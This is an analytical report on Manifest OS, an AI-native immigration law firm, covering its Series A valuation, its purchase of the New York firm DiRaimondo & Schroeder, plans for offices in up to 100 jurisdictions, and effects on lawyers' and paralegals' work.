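There is no clear sign yet that Manifest's prices have fallen. The promotional page is probably older, because the lawyers' past cases are given as 25,000 there and 250,000 on newer pages. It lists the same starting prices for the O-1 and E-2 as the firm's guide for founders. This is weak evidence, because the pages are undated and not every client pays the starting price. Clients may also be getting more for the same fee.

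### The April 2026 funding round

On 28 April 2026 Manifest OS announced that it had raised $60m at a valuation of $750m in a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Kleiner Perkins, First Round Capital and Quiet Capital also invested. If the valuation includes the new money, the investors received about 8% of the company.

Menlo Ventures compared Manifest to Uber, one of its earlier investments. Uber put more drivers on the road, and people took trips they would not otherwise have taken. Manifest cannot create more lawyers, but Menlo expects AI to let each one serve many more clients, and expects cheaper, more predictable advice to bring in people who now go without legal help.

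The comparison fits some visas better than others. O-1s have no annual limit, so better advice could lead more people to apply. Congress caps new H-1Bs for most employers at 85,000 a year, and demand has usually exceeded that number. Lower legal fees would not raise the cap, so Manifest would mostly have to win H-1B work from other firms.

The size of the market also attracted Menlo, which noted that the 80th-largest law firm has revenue of about $800m and the 200th almost $300m. Manifest served only individual immigrants when Menlo first invested. It has since added employers, which can bring many cases at a time.

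The other investors made a similar bet on selling legal services rather than software. Ilya Fushman of Kleiner Perkins expects much of the industry's value to go to AI-native services. Michael Bloch of Quiet Capital wrote that the real opportunity was to use AI to provide better legal services directly, according to Legal IT Insider's *Manifest OS raises $60m Series A to build AI-native law firm model*.

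Manifest OS also called the round the largest Series A ever in legal technology. Legal IT Insider objected that Eudia, another legal AI company, had raised $105m in its Series A in 2025. A Manifest representative replied that only $30m of that was committed upfront and the other $75m depended on Eudia buying other companies.

If that account of Eudia's terms is right, Manifest's round included more unconditional money than Eudia's but was smaller in total. "Largest" is defensible on the first measure, but the announcement did not mention the condition. The size of a round is also weak evidence about the business, since it reflects what investors expect rather than what the company has earned.

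### What the valuation assumes

Dan Mishin reported tenfold revenue growth to Rose, but without a starting figure, that could mean growth from $1m to $10m or from $10m to $100m. The April valuation would be 75 times revenue in the first case and 7.5 times in the second. It is also unclear whether Mishin meant the revenue of Manifest OS or of the law firms it supports, and whether he was comparing one month with another or one year with another.

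If each of the firm's 3,000 engagements up to April were one case at a listed starting price, fees over the eighteen months would total roughly $10m (if all were H-1Bs) to $27m (if all were EB-1s), or about $7m to $18m a year. The valuation would then be roughly 40 to 110 times annual fees.

This estimate could be far off, because an engagement may not be a single case. A fast-growing company would also have been earning more by April than its eighteen-month average. On the other hand, clients pay the law firms, and Manifest OS may receive only part of the fees.

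A valuation this high depends on future growth. If investors eventually valued Manifest at three times its annual revenue, a multiple chosen only for illustration, it would need revenue of $250m to be worth $750m. That revenue is close to Menlo's figure for the 200th-largest law firm. At $7,000 a case, Manifest would have to handle about 36,000 cases a year, 18 times the rate of engagements up to April. For investors to get several times their money back, its revenue would have to be much higher.

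A higher multiple would be reasonable if software made Manifest far more profitable than an ordinary law firm. The company has not published its profits, the hours its lawyers spend on a case or the cost of its software, so outsiders cannot check whether it does. Tenfold growth would show strong demand, but a company can also grow quickly by charging less than its work costs.

### Keeping the software and reinvesting the profits

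Manifest OS supplies its software only to practices under its own brand, although Bloomberg Law's *AI Legal Firm Manifest OS Raises Funds at $750 Million Value* (2026) described the company as selling AI software to lawyers. Mishin called the restriction a "hard choice" and argued that existing firms often depend on billing more hours.

That is a good reason not to rely on hourly firms as customers, but it does not explain why Manifest refuses to sell to the many immigration firms that charge fixed fees, which would also benefit from faster work. The more likely reason is that Manifest wants their clients. A software supplier earns a subscription from each law firm, while a company that runs the whole service can share in the $7,000 fee.

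This choice means Manifest OS gives up income from software sales, which usually need fewer staff than legal work, and has to help its lawyers find clients. It also can't point to independent immigration firms paying for the software and renewing their contracts, which would be evidence that it worked.

Manifest OS also promises that the law firms it supports will spend their profits on research and development rather than partner bonuses. It expects this to make good legal services steadily cheaper. Clients could benefit if the research makes cases quicker and the firms pass on the savings.

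The promise to reinvest profits is hard to rely on, because the announcement sets no minimum share and no time period. It also does not explain how the money would reach the research team, which presumably sits at Manifest OS. If the law firms fund development through their software fees, "reinvestment" may just mean paying their supplier. Venture investors can wait for the company to grow before taking money out, but they will eventually want a return.

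### The purchase of DiRaimondo & Schroeder

In early December 2026, Manifest announced that it had bought DiRaimondo & Schroeder, a New York immigration firm, for about $5m, mostly in shares. The founding partners had turned down an offer of at least $10m from a private equity buyer, according to *AI法律初创收购律所 开启硅谷律所整合新浪潮* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The firm's staff will join Manifest Law and use Manifest OS's software for administrative work.

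CFi.CN gives the firm's age as 14 years, but co-founder Sarah Schroeder says in Women Owned Law's *October 2023 Member Spotlight* (2023) that the firm opened in January 2015, which makes it almost 12 years old. The error is a reason for some caution about the article's other figures, including the price.

The firm is based in Brooklyn and mainly serves companies that hire from abroad. Schroeder and her partner had worked together at a large corporate immigration firm and left without knowing whether they would have any clients. Several clients followed them, and all were still with the firm in 2023.

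The founders may have accepted the lower price because they expect the shares to rise. At the April valuation, $5m is about 0.7% of Manifest OS, assuming the shares are in that company. If the whole payment were in shares, the company would have to be worth about $1.5bn for the founders' stake to reach $10m, or more if later funding rounds diluted it.

Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, and if the company does badly, venture investors often get their money back before other shareholders. But the private equity offer may have had drawbacks too, such as payments that depended on future profits. The two headline prices are therefore not directly comparable.

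The work of running a business may have been another reason. Schroeder warned new owners in 2023 that it often takes up more than half the job and leaves less time for law. Manifest's back office could take over much of that work, though a private equity buyer might have offered similar help.

CFi.CN does not specify which Manifest company bought the firm. New York does not let non-lawyers own law firms, so a lawyer-owned entity under the Manifest brand may have to take on its lawyers and clients.

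### Why an AI company would buy a law firm

Buying a firm brings in experienced lawyers and regular corporate clients at once. Without the purchase, Manifest would have to recruit lawyers one by one and persuade each client to leave a firm it already knows.

The buyer can then use its software on the firm's existing cases. Suppose the acquired firm handles 300 cases a year on the terms of the earlier example. If the software cuts each case from 20 hours to eight, the yearly margin rises from $1.5m to $2.04m. It also frees 3,600 hours, enough for another 450 cases. Those cases would add much more to the margin, but only if the firm can find the clients. If it cannot, and keeps paying the same staff, the margin will stay at $1.5m.

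A purchase can also look attractive because of how investors value the two businesses. Suppose investors value Manifest at 20 times its revenue, and it buys a firm with $3m in revenue for $5m. On paper, the new revenue adds $60m to Manifest's value. This would give Manifest a reason to keep buying firms whether or not its software improves their work.

According to CFi.CN, Manifest believes the purchase may be the first American roll-up by an AI-native law firm. A roll-up means buying many small businesses and combining them, so one purchase is at most the start of one. Eudia, another legal AI company, was already planning acquisitions in 2025, judging by its funding terms as Manifest described them in April.

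Investors have bought and combined law firms without using an AI-native model. Lawfront, a British group backed by private equity, had made 18 acquisitions by September 2026, according to LawFuel's *Lawfront Hits £175m As Private Equity Legal Roll-Up Adds Two More Firms* (2026). Manifest would have to show that its software adds to the usual benefits of size, such as shared marketing and billing.

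Other AI-native firms want different things from an established practice. When the Wall Street firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges began to wind down, three of them sought its brand, precedents or remaining lawyers, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firms Circle What Is Left of Weil Gotshal* (2026). One was Crosby, a two-year-old firm that reviews contracts. PYMNTS's *AI Law Firm Crosby Bids for Weil Gotshal’s Name and Data* (2026) reported that Crosby had bid for the name and internal data of Weil, which had more than $2bn in revenue the year before.

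A famous name could help a young firm win clients, and an AI system could learn from old documents how experienced lawyers work. But many of those documents belong to clients or are confidential, so a buyer may not be allowed to use them. Manifest's purchase is smaller, and it is more practical because the lawyers who know the clients come with the firm.

### What could go wrong

Clients followed DiRaimondo & Schroeder's founders out of a large firm in 2015 and could follow them out of Manifest. Professional rules generally prevent a law firm from stopping its lawyers from competing after they leave. Payment in shares gives the founders a reason to stay, especially if they have to earn the shares over several years, but clients could still leave.

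Some clients may also have chosen a small firm because they did not want a large one. A standard portal and a central team could give them quicker answers, or could separate them from the lawyers they trust. Moving open cases to new software is also risky because a missed deadline or a wrongly copied date could make a worker lose their legal status.

More purchases would make these problems harder to manage. Each new firm would have its own templates, fee agreements and habits, and Manifest would have to combine them while opening offices abroad. If it let every firm carry on as before, it would lose the consistency it promises clients.

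Acquisitions would also make Manifest's growth figures harder to interpret. The tenfold increase that Mishin reported in November came before this deal was announced, but revenue in 2027 will include fees from DiRaimondo & Schroeder's clients. Investors will need to see those fees separately to know how fast the original business is growing.

The purchase makes it easier for Manifest to compare lawyers' results before and after they start using its software, because DiRaimondo & Schroeder's lawyers should keep serving many of the same employers.

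## Serving employers in 100 jurisdictions

A company that employs foreign staff in several countries needs permits under each country's rules. Suppose a Texas software company has 400 foreign staff in 12 countries. Without a global immigration provider, its HR manager has to find an adviser in each country, compare bills in different currencies and track when each permit expires. If the manager misses an expiry date, an engineer in Singapore may have to stop working.

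A global immigration provider obtains an employer's permits and gives it a single point of contact, one report of expiry dates and spending, and a forecast of the permits it will need. Manifest Law offers all of this to employers that need more than 50 visas a year or hire in several countries.

US policy has given American employers more reason to want such a service. For example, the government now charges $100,000 for some H-1B visas. Envoy Global (2026) surveyed 519 HR and mobility staff and found that 61% had moved employees out of the US because of visa barriers, up from 49% a year earlier. In the same survey, 83% said they would prefer a single provider for US and foreign immigration. Envoy sells that service, so it has an interest in the result. The survey also does not show how much employers would pay for it.

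### How the established firms cover the world

A provider can open its own offices, which lets it choose, train and supervise the staff. This works well in countries with many cases, but five permit applications a year are not enough to keep one adviser busy.

The provider can also pass cases to a network of independent firms. Adding a country this way is quick and cheap because the local firm already has staff and any licence it needs. However, the provider has less control over the work, and the local firm may put its own clients first.

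Under a third arrangement, a central team deals with the client and prepares the case, and local counsel checks it against national rules and files it. The central team can apply the same standards everywhere. But two sets of people work on each case, and a local lawyer responsible for the filing may want to redo much of the central team's work.

Most large providers combine these methods. Fragomen, the biggest specialist immigration law firm, had more than 6,000 professionals and nearly 70 offices in September 2025, and served over 170 countries. It reaches some of them through outside "Local Advisor" partners, according to *Fragomen, Del Rey, Bernsen & Loewy LLP*, an older profile by SHRM, an American association for HR professionals.

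BAL, the firm that Jeff Joseph and Haesung Kim left for Manifest, claims similar coverage with 13 offices, all in the US (BAL, 2026). Abroad, it has an alliance with the accounting and consulting group Deloitte. Chambers describes the alliance as combining central advice with local expertise in more than 135 countries.

Newland Chase, where Sophy King once worked, belongs to the visa company CIBT, which says it has more than 1,500 experts and serves over 180 countries. CIBT's *Worldwide Leaders*, a page that appears to date from about 2019, lists 60 offices in 27 countries. King's more recent employer, Envoy, also says it serves more than 180 countries, but it has its own practices in only six outside the US: Canada, Ireland, the UK, France, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Envoy has more than 650 employees, according to Envoy Global's *About Us*.

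The London law firm Kingsley Napley offers the service closest to the one Manifest plans. Kingsley Napley's *The KN Global immigration service* describes a central hub that coordinates partner firms in more than 70 countries. Each client gets a main contact, online case tracking and reports of expiry dates.

| Provider | Its own presence | Countries served | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragomen | Nearly 70 offices | 170+ | Local partner firms |
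| BAL | 13 US offices | 170+ | Deloitte |
| Newland Chase and CIBT | 60+ offices in 27 countries (about 2019) | 180+ | Partner firms |
| Envoy Global | US and six other countries | 180+ | Probably partner firms |
| Kingsley Napley | One central hub | 70+ | Partner firms |
| Manifest Law | Phoenix and New York | 20+, with a target of 100+ | Local counsel |

These country counts are imprecise. BAL's January announcement gives 170 countries, while *Berry Appleman & Leiden LLP and Deloitte UK to Form Alliance* gives 185. "Serving" a country can mean having a busy office there or knowing a lawyer to call. An employer would learn more by asking how many permits the provider obtained in that country last year and who did the work.

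### Manifest's answer to uneven quality

Manifest promises each employer an account manager in the US and dedicated support in each time zone, in addition to local counsel, a central global team and one software system.

Dan Mishin's complaint about uneven quality is believable, since 54% of respondents to Envoy's survey were considering a new provider, mainly because of service quality and customer experience. His more specific point was that quality varied between countries, and the published findings do not show whether it did.

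Under its plan, Manifest will still depend on local lawyers with different habits and workloads, as its rivals do, and this is the most likely cause of the problem. To get consistent work from these lawyers, it would have to agree deadlines with them, check samples of their cases and stop using those who fall short.

The software helps only if local counsel use it. A lawyer in Warsaw who works for five global providers may not want to enter the same case in five portals. Manifest's central staff would then have to copy updates from emails, and the employer's report would omit anything the lawyer had not yet emailed.

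A single system is also less unusual than Mishin suggests. Newland Chase sells ImmiSMART, software that brings together a company's travel and mobility programmes, and Fragomen has several products of its own. Manifest may have an advantage because it can design its software and working methods at the same time, whereas an older firm has to connect existing systems and offices. But Manifest will have to show that its reports are more accurate or its cases faster.

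Software can take over form filling and reminders, so the small teams King wants may be enough for routine work. But small teams are more vulnerable when people leave. If one member of a three-person team resigns while another is on holiday, the remaining adviser has to handle every urgent case.

### Forecasting next year's permits

King's example of telling a client it will need 20 work permits next year is realistic for some employers. Suppose the Texas company has 14 sponsored staff in London whose visas expire next year, and it expects two of them to leave, so it will need 12 extensions. If it also plans to hire 32 engineers and one in four usually needs a visa, it will need eight new visas, for a total of 20.

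The 12 extensions are fairly certain because the software already holds the expiry dates. The other eight depend on the company's hiring. The total falls to 16 if the company hires half as many engineers as planned, and rises to 28 if half of the 32 engineers need visas. Manifest says it bases its forecasts on past trends, hiring plans, growth and future sponsorship needs, but it has not published how accurate they are.

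A forecast can still save money. The adviser could tell the company to budget for government fees, start collecting documents early or hire in a country where permits are easier to get. The company could also ask an engineer to renew a passport that would otherwise delay the application.

Rule changes can make the forecast wrong. On 22 July 2025 the UK removed more than 100 occupations from its Skilled Worker route, so employers that had planned to recruit for those jobs through the route no longer could. An adviser who follows policy closely might have warned them, but no one could have predicted the change from past visa data alone.

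### What software can carry across borders

If an engineer moves from London to Singapore, much of the file can be reused, including the passport details, degree certificate and employment history. The employer can follow both cases in one portal. But the legal work has to start again because Singapore has its own tests for a work pass.

| What can carry over | What Manifest must build or find in each country |
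|---|---|
| Personal and job details | Current rules and eligibility tests |
| Copies of passports and qualifications | Government forms and approved translations |
| Task lists, messages and deadlines | Access to government portals |
| Reports of spending and expiry dates | Licences and qualified advisers |
| General drafting tools | Local examples and knowledge of how officials decide |

AI makes some of this local work cheaper. It can translate an employment contract for the central team in seconds, but many governments accept only certified translations. It can also fill in a new form quickly once someone has worked out what each question means in local law.

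Keeping up with rule changes takes continuing work. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, Malawi introduced new visa fees, Chad stopped issuing visas to Americans, and Guatemala and Slovenia created permits for remote workers, according to EY's *Global immigration trends and highlights*. Clark Hill's *August 2026 Outbound Immigration and Global Mobility Recap* reported that on 6 August Canada stopped requiring applicants for one type of work permit to be working for the organisation abroad already.

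Software can watch government websites for changes like these, but someone who knows the country still has to decide which open cases a change affects. Manifest's current expertise is mostly American, and all four former officials on its government strategy team come from US agencies or courts.

### Who may file, and who may own the firm

National rules also limit how far Manifest can copy its London office. The UK, Singapore and Germany show the range.

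| Country | Who may file or help | Who may own the adviser's firm |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The employer sponsors the worker, who applies for the visa; paid advisers must be qualified | Outside investors may own it, subject to the regulator's checks |
| Singapore | The employer or a licensed employment agent applies for the work pass | An employment agency does not need to belong to lawyers |
| Germany | The worker applies, or the employer can start a fast-track procedure with the worker's authority; lawyers give most paid legal advice | Lawyers and certain other professionals may own a law firm, but purely financial investors may not |

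Manifest could therefore own a business in London or Singapore if it obtained the right licence. In Germany, its investors could not buy into a law firm, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that EU law allows this ban. Manifest would probably need an independent German lawyer to give legal advice, although its own staff could collect documents and report to the client.

Larger companies have also had to divide their services between countries. According to Deloitte's *Global Immigration*, alongside its alliance with BAL, Deloitte bought BAL's operations outside the US to expand in important locations. BAL remained a separate American law firm. Deloitte's US firm, which provides no legal services, took no part in the purchase or the alliance.

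Fragomen's offices have also been either law firms or immigration consultancies, depending on local law, according to an older company description copied on Parsers VC. Manifest could do the same, but every new type of business brings its own owners, insurance and compliance work.

### Can Manifest open 40 offices in a year?

Manifest claimed more than 20 jurisdictions in July 2026, so to reach 100 it would have to add about 80, or one every four or five days. This is achievable if a jurisdiction counts as soon as Manifest has a local lawyer who will take its cases, since one agreement with a regional firm could add several.

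Opening the 40 offices is much harder. Manifest would have to open one about every nine days, while finding staff and obtaining licences. Fragomen, founded in 1951, has nearly 70 offices, an average of less than one a year. After 25 years, Envoy has its own practices in six foreign countries. Software may let Manifest grow faster than they did, but it does not make regulators process applications sooner.

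Cost is a further obstacle. If each office had three people, each costing $120,000 a year including rent and equipment, 40 offices would cost $14.4m a year, which Manifest OS could afford for a while from its $60m funding round. An office in each of 100 countries would cost $36m a year, more than half of the round.

Each team would also need enough work to cover its costs. At an illustrative fee of $3,000 a permit, a team that costs $360,000 a year would have to handle 120 permits a year to break even. A hundred such teams would need 12,000 permits a year, six times the rate of client engagements that Manifest OS reported up to April 2026. London could probably support such a team, but many small countries could not.

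The most practical plan would put teams in perhaps 10 or 15 busy countries and use local counsel elsewhere. That would fall short of 40 offices, and of King's wish for a team in every country unless she counts local counsel's staff. Manifest could get closer to 40 by renting desks in shared offices or buying firms abroad, as it has done in New York. A rented desk would add little for clients, whereas an acquired firm would bring experienced staff but take longer to integrate.

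The practices King unified at Newland Chase already had staff and clients. At Manifest she has to create many new practices while making them work the same way, so missing the one-year deadline would not mean the model had failed. Opening offices late would be better for clients than opening them without enough trained staff.

### Why London comes first

London's time zone probably helped, along with demand from American clients and rules that let outside investors own an immigration firm. Staff there can speak to Singapore in the morning and New York in the afternoon. The city also has experienced people to hire, since Fragomen's European managing partner works there and Deloitte's UK firm sponsors the alliance with BAL. The London office could therefore help Manifest even if most of its cases concern other countries.

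The British market is shrinking. The government issued 234,841 work visas, including those for family members, in the year to June 2026, according to the Home Office's *Why do people come to the UK?* (2026). This was 18% fewer than the year before and 62% below the 2023 peak. Of these visas, 26,894 went to main applicants on the Skilled Worker route, a fall of 30%.

Application figures suggest the decline is continuing. *UK Skilled Worker Visa Applications From Abroad Fall 42%* (2026), an article on the immigration advice website Workpermit.com, reported that these applications fell 42% in the year to October.

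Stricter rules explain much of it. The government has raised the minimum salary for a skilled work visa to £41,700 and now requires degree-level work and better English, according to the Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026). Some employers will stop recruiting abroad, while others may need more advice on whether a job still qualifies.

The fall is smaller among technology companies, Manifest's likely clients, which leaves more work to compete for than the overall figures suggest. Skilled Worker visas for IT professionals dropped by only 7%, to 4,674, while those for food preparation and hospitality trades fell by 76%. IT remained the most common occupation among main applicants.

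Extensions are a larger source of work than new arrivals. The Home Office granted 196,097 Skilled Worker extensions in the year to June 2026, up 11%. That was about three for every Skilled Worker visa it issued abroad. Both figures include family members. Many extensions went to people who arrived in 2022 and 2023, so the number may fall once that group has renewed.

But the government has also doubled the standard wait for permanent settlement from five years to ten, which it expects to affect 500,000 people. Many of them will need at least one more extension. Extensions suit Manifest's software because expiry dates are easy to track and the firm can reuse much of the worker's earlier file.

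Refusals across the Skilled Worker and Health and Care Worker routes have also risen, from 7% of decisions in 2023 to 15% in the year to June 2026. This may make employers more willing to pay for advice. But the 15% figure includes care work, where the Home Office has been especially strict, so the risk for a software engineer may be much lower.

Manifest will probably have to win most of its British clients from other advisers. DavidsonMorris' *UK Immigration Statistics 2025* reports many employers with sponsor licences in the year to June 2025, but far fewer new licences than before. Many existing sponsors already have a lawyer or handle simple cases themselves. Manifest's best prospects are therefore the London offices of its American clients, which can add British permits to a service their parent company already uses.

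## What the model changes for lawyers and paralegals

Manifest splits up work that a lawyer in a small practice often does alone. Its lawyers handle strategy and advice, while AI agents fill in forms and write first drafts. Manifest OS's paralegals, administrators and legal writers do most of the rest, from client intake to collecting payment, under lawyers' supervision.

In practice, the division is less clear. Manifest Law's *Paralegal*, a job advertisement that has since closed, lists duties including preparing government forms, drafting expert letters and helping to write the argument for O-1 and green card petitions. The company also assigns much of this work to AI agents, so paralegals probably correct and complete what the software produces.

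Lawyers also still run cases. *Manifest Law vs. BAL* (Ma, 2026), an advertisement for the firm, says that at least two lawyers review each petition and that one of them is the client's case manager.

Sophy King told Rose that immigration lawyers want more time with their clients, but an employer may deal mainly with a paralegal manager. According to Manifest OS's *Paralegal Manager* job advert, the successful applicant would be the main link between clients and the legal team. The job required eight years of paralegal experience, but immigration experience was only a bonus.

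### Do lawyers lose two-thirds of their time?

In its April 2026 funding announcement, Manifest OS claimed, without giving a source, that many lawyers in small and solo practices spend up to two-thirds of their time on non-legal work. The figure probably comes from Clio, whose yearly reports draw on the hours that users record in its software. *Highlights from the 2023 Legal Trends Report* said that nearly two-thirds of the working day did not go to billable client work. 2Civility, an American website about the legal profession, had reported a similar result from Clio's 2022 data.

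But unbilled time can include idle time as well as administrative work. Clio assumes an eight-hour day and calculates how much of it is billable. National Jurist's *Lawyers only bill 2.3 hours a day* attributes the low share in 2017 to lawyers having too much administrative work and firms having too few clients. Hours when a lawyer has no work would therefore count toward the two-thirds.

Lawyers in firms of up to 29 lawyers told Thomson Reuters they spent 61% of their time practising law in 2023, up from 56% the year before, according to LawSites' *Small Law Firms Made Progress This Year on Their Biggest Challenge* (2023). In an older survey of small firms, reported by the American legal news site Above the Law, lawyers spent 61% of their time practising law, 12% talking to clients, 11% managing the firm and 10% on administrative tasks.

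The table adds newer figures from Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* and a British figure from LEAP's *Legal professionals lose nearly 18 weeks a year to non-billable work*. Both companies sell software to law firms.

| Source | What it measures | Result | Remaining or non-billable time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, 2022 | Billable share of an eight-hour day | 33% | 67% |
| Clio, 2025 | The same | 39% | 61% |
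| Clio, 2026 projection | The same | 42% | 58% |
| Thomson Reuters, 2023 | Time practising law in small firms | 61% | 39% |
| Above the Law, older survey | Time practising law or talking to clients | 73% | 27% |
| LEAP, UK | Non-billable weeks a year | Nearly 18 | About 35% |

Some lawyers may well spend two-thirds of their time on non-legal work, but the typical share in small firms is probably between a quarter and two-fifths.

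This limits what Manifest can gain by taking over administration. Manifest Law's *Immigration Attorney*, an advertisement from early 2026, offered to make lawyers ten times as productive and triple their earnings. A lawyer who spends a third of the day on legal work could do three times as much by spending the whole day on it, but one who already spends 61% of the day on it could do at most 64% more. Any larger gain would require doing the legal work itself faster.

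### From a platform to a payroll

Manifest began as a platform on which lawyers built their own practices, much as they do at Keystone Law. In April, Dan Mishin told Legal Futures that he wanted lawyers who would employ others. He hoped to support 100 to 200 firms within five years, and those firms would then employ thousands of lawyers.

Manifest Law has since added direct employment while keeping that model. Its careers page, *AI-powered. Boutique quality. Enterprise scale*, lists openings for "practice owners" as well as ordinary posts for lawyers and paralegals. The terms below come from three Manifest Law job-board advertisements: *Junior Immigration Attorney*, *Contract Immigration Attorney* and *Senior Business Immigration Attorney*. These are the terms the firm offers, which may differ from what its lawyers earn.

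| Role | Experience required | Advertised yearly pay | Financial risk | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior employee | 2+ years | $100,000–$160,000 | Mostly Manifest's | Runs cases with a senior lawyer's guidance |
| Contract lawyer | 4+ years | $130,000–$250,000, or over $300,000 at high volume | The lawyer's, because pay depends on cases | Chooses how many cases to take |
| Senior employee | 10+ years | $200,000–$250,000 base | Shared, because pay also depends on the practice | Leads a team and answers for its profit |
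| Practice owner | Not stated | $200,000 to over $1m | Probably mostly the lawyer's | Has their own team and clients, under Manifest's brand |

Paying lawyers by the case can shift the main risk of a fixed fee to them. Suppose a contract lawyer receives $2,500 for a petition that takes ten hours, or $250 an hour. If USCIS asks for more evidence and the work doubles, the rate falls to $125 an hour. The advertisement offers higher fees for complex cases but does not mention extra pay for responding to these requests.

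The contract terms also seem at odds with the firm's promise of manageable caseloads. In its advertisement, the firm offers the highest pay to lawyers who run an "aggressive docket", although every case must still meet its standards.

A salary protects a lawyer when work is scarce and spares juniors from finding clients. Senior employees get less of this protection, because Manifest expects them to bring in business through their own contacts. They also have less freedom than a practice owner, though even an owner has to use Manifest's brand and pricing model.

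King's preference for employing people makes sense in London. If advisers ran separate firms, each firm would probably need its own registration with the Immigration Advice Authority (IAA). Employing advisers lets King set a single standard for the work, but Manifest has to pay salaries before the office has enough clients.

### Whom Manifest recruits

Manifest says it has accepted fewer than 1% of more than 5,000 applicants. This suggests that many lawyers are interested, but it is weak evidence of the quality of those accepted. Even the junior post requires two years of immigration practice, so the firm may have rejected many applicants simply for lacking experience.

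The senior hires bring skills that software does not easily supply. Jeff Joseph, formerly of BAL, has almost 30 years' experience and has won several court cases against the US government, according to Manifest Law. One of those cases overturned a wage rule that would have made H-1B workers much more expensive to employ. Haesung Kim, a former BAL partner, oversaw more than 100 people there, according to Manifest Law's *Haesung Kim*. That management experience should help a company that wants many small teams to work the same way.

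Joseph's appointment also gave Manifest standing in the profession, because he was then president of the American Immigration Lawyers Association, which has about 18,000 members. But he joined in a personal capacity, and Manifest Law said that the association was not endorsing the firm.

King told Rose that a company using AI properly can keep its team small "on purpose". Even with only three people in each of 40 offices, Manifest would have to hire 120 people in a year, or about one every three days. If it accepted only 1% of applicants, it would need 12,000 applicants, more than twice the number of lawyers who had applied by April. It will probably have to accept a larger share, buy existing firms or open fewer offices.

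### Fewer junior jobs or more clients?

AI could reduce the number of junior jobs, let firms serve more people at lower prices, or do both. Suppose a visa case takes five hours of lawyers' time and 15 hours of paralegals' time, and software cuts each to four hours. If the firm then handles twice as many cases, its lawyers work 60% more hours in total and its paralegals work 47% fewer. The paralegals would keep all their hours only if the firm handled 3.75 times as many cases as before. That much growth is more plausible for O-1 visas than for H-1Bs, which are capped.

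Clio gives the highest estimate of how much legal work AI could replace. In Stanford Law School's *Mathew Kerbis* (2026), a talk by the founder of the legal startup Practi, Kerbis cited Clio's finding that AI can already automate 75% of law firms' billable hours. Clio combined its own data with O*NET, a US database of the tasks each occupation involves. The estimate covers both lawyers and their staff.

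This figure is only indirect support for the fear of fewer junior jobs, because it concerns tasks that AI could do, not jobs that firms have cut. It also looks high compared with Harvey's tests, which suggest that a person would still have to check and finish much of the work.

The evidence that firms have plenty of work is better. Demand for US law firms surged in 2025, and profits per lawyer at the 100 largest were nearly 54% higher than in 2019, according to ABA Journal's *Law firms saw surge in demand and profits in 2025* (2026). Busy firms have less reason to cut staff. But clients have not obviously seen lower prices, since average billing rates rose 7.4% in 2025, a figure Manifest OS cited.

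Smaller firms were slower than larger ones to make money from AI. According to Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*, 71% of solo lawyers and 75% of small firms were using it, but fewer than a third had increased their revenue with it. Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* reports that Clio surveyed nearly 3,000 legal professionals, including 1,202 of its own customers.

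Clio's 2026 report is more positive. Among people at firms of all sizes that use AI, 64% said it had helped revenue, up from 36% in 2025. Firms using Clio's own AI earned 8.1% more per responsible lawyer than comparable firms without it. Better-run firms may be more likely to buy the product, and Clio has an interest in the result. Firms can raise revenue per lawyer by serving more clients or by employing fewer lawyers, and this figure does not distinguish between the two.

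The time savings in Clio's data are modest so far. The projected rise in billable time from 39% to 42% of the day amounts to about 14 minutes. Some of the longer-term increase predates generative AI, since the share had already risen from 28% in 2016 to 33% in 2022. In the UK, LEAP's chief executive, Craig Matthews, said AI was already saving time at firms that had adopted it, but he, like Clio, was promoting software.

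None of these figures includes trainees or paralegals. Manifest's job advertisements are more direct evidence of how its model affects junior jobs, and they offer little to beginners. The firm asked even paralegals for at least three years' experience. By contrast, Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *Paralegal*, an advertisement that closed in October 2026, was for an entry-level post preparing documents and drafting letters. Two employers are too few to show a trend, though, and many young companies prefer experienced staff whether or not they use AI.

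American paralegals may also face competition from abroad. Manifest offered paralegals $15 to $25 an hour and welcomed applicants from outside the US. *Immigration Paralegal*, an advertisement from the large US law firm Morgan Lewis, offered $62,000 to $99,200 a year, or roughly $30 to $48 an hour for full-time work. Another Manifest Law listing, also called *Paralegal*, offered $60,000 to $90,000, so the lower rate may have been meant mainly for staff abroad. If Manifest relies on staff abroad, part of its cost advantage comes from lower wages rather than AI.

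### Learning to review a draft

Junior lawyers have traditionally learned by doing the drafting that AI now does. In Sequoia Capital's *Deal Velocity, Not Billable Hours*, Ryan Daniel of the AI-native firm Crosby compared a law firm to a teaching hospital, where people learn mainly through repetition.

A junior who writes an O-1 petition has to find evidence for every claim, and learns which claims are weak. One who starts with a finished draft can check the dates and exhibits but may not notice a missing argument. For example, someone who has never had to explain why a prize matters may not see that the explanation is missing.

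Lawyers who check AI output poorly already risk court penalties. In 2025, US and other courts issued at least 160 orders punishing or threatening to punish lawyers over content that AI had invented, according to a database cited by Law360. Most of the cases involved small firms.

Manifest's junior lawyers still draft petition letters and answer requests for evidence, with a senior lawyer as mentor. The firm has software that compares drafts with quality standards and past decisions, which could give juniors quick feedback. It would be less useful for unusual cases with few past decisions for comparison.

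Juniors could learn to review by drafting some petitions without AI, then comparing their work with the software's draft and a senior lawyer's edits. Manifest could take the edits from its activity log, and use drafts with planted mistakes for practice as well as for testing.

This training takes time that a fixed-fee firm cannot bill to clients. If a petition takes a junior 20 hours unaided instead of eight, doing two a month that way would add 24 hours, or about 15% of the junior's working time. Senior contract lawyers have a similar problem, because Manifest expects them to mentor colleagues but pays them by the case.

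Remote work also makes informal teaching harder. The New York advertisement from early 2026 required lawyers to be in the office five days a week, but according to the senior lawyer's advertisement, the firm's whole legal side works remotely. A junior at home has to arrange a call to ask a question that a colleague at the next desk could answer in a minute.

In London, the IAA can allow a firm to take on supervised trainees, but one trainee in a team of three would leave two people to handle the cases and teach. King could instead hire advisers whom larger firms have already trained, as Manifest has done in the US, but this works only while those firms keep training beginners.

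## Other AI-native law firms in Britain and the United States

Manifest is one of a growing number of law firms that call themselves AI-native. James Sutton, the founder of another, Carta Law, predicts that such firms will make up as much as 75% of the legal market within three years and eventually all of it, according to *Rise of the machines*, an article by Cox (2026) in the British magazine Legal Business. Lawyers disagree about what "AI-native" means, so whether Sutton is right depends partly on which firms are counted.

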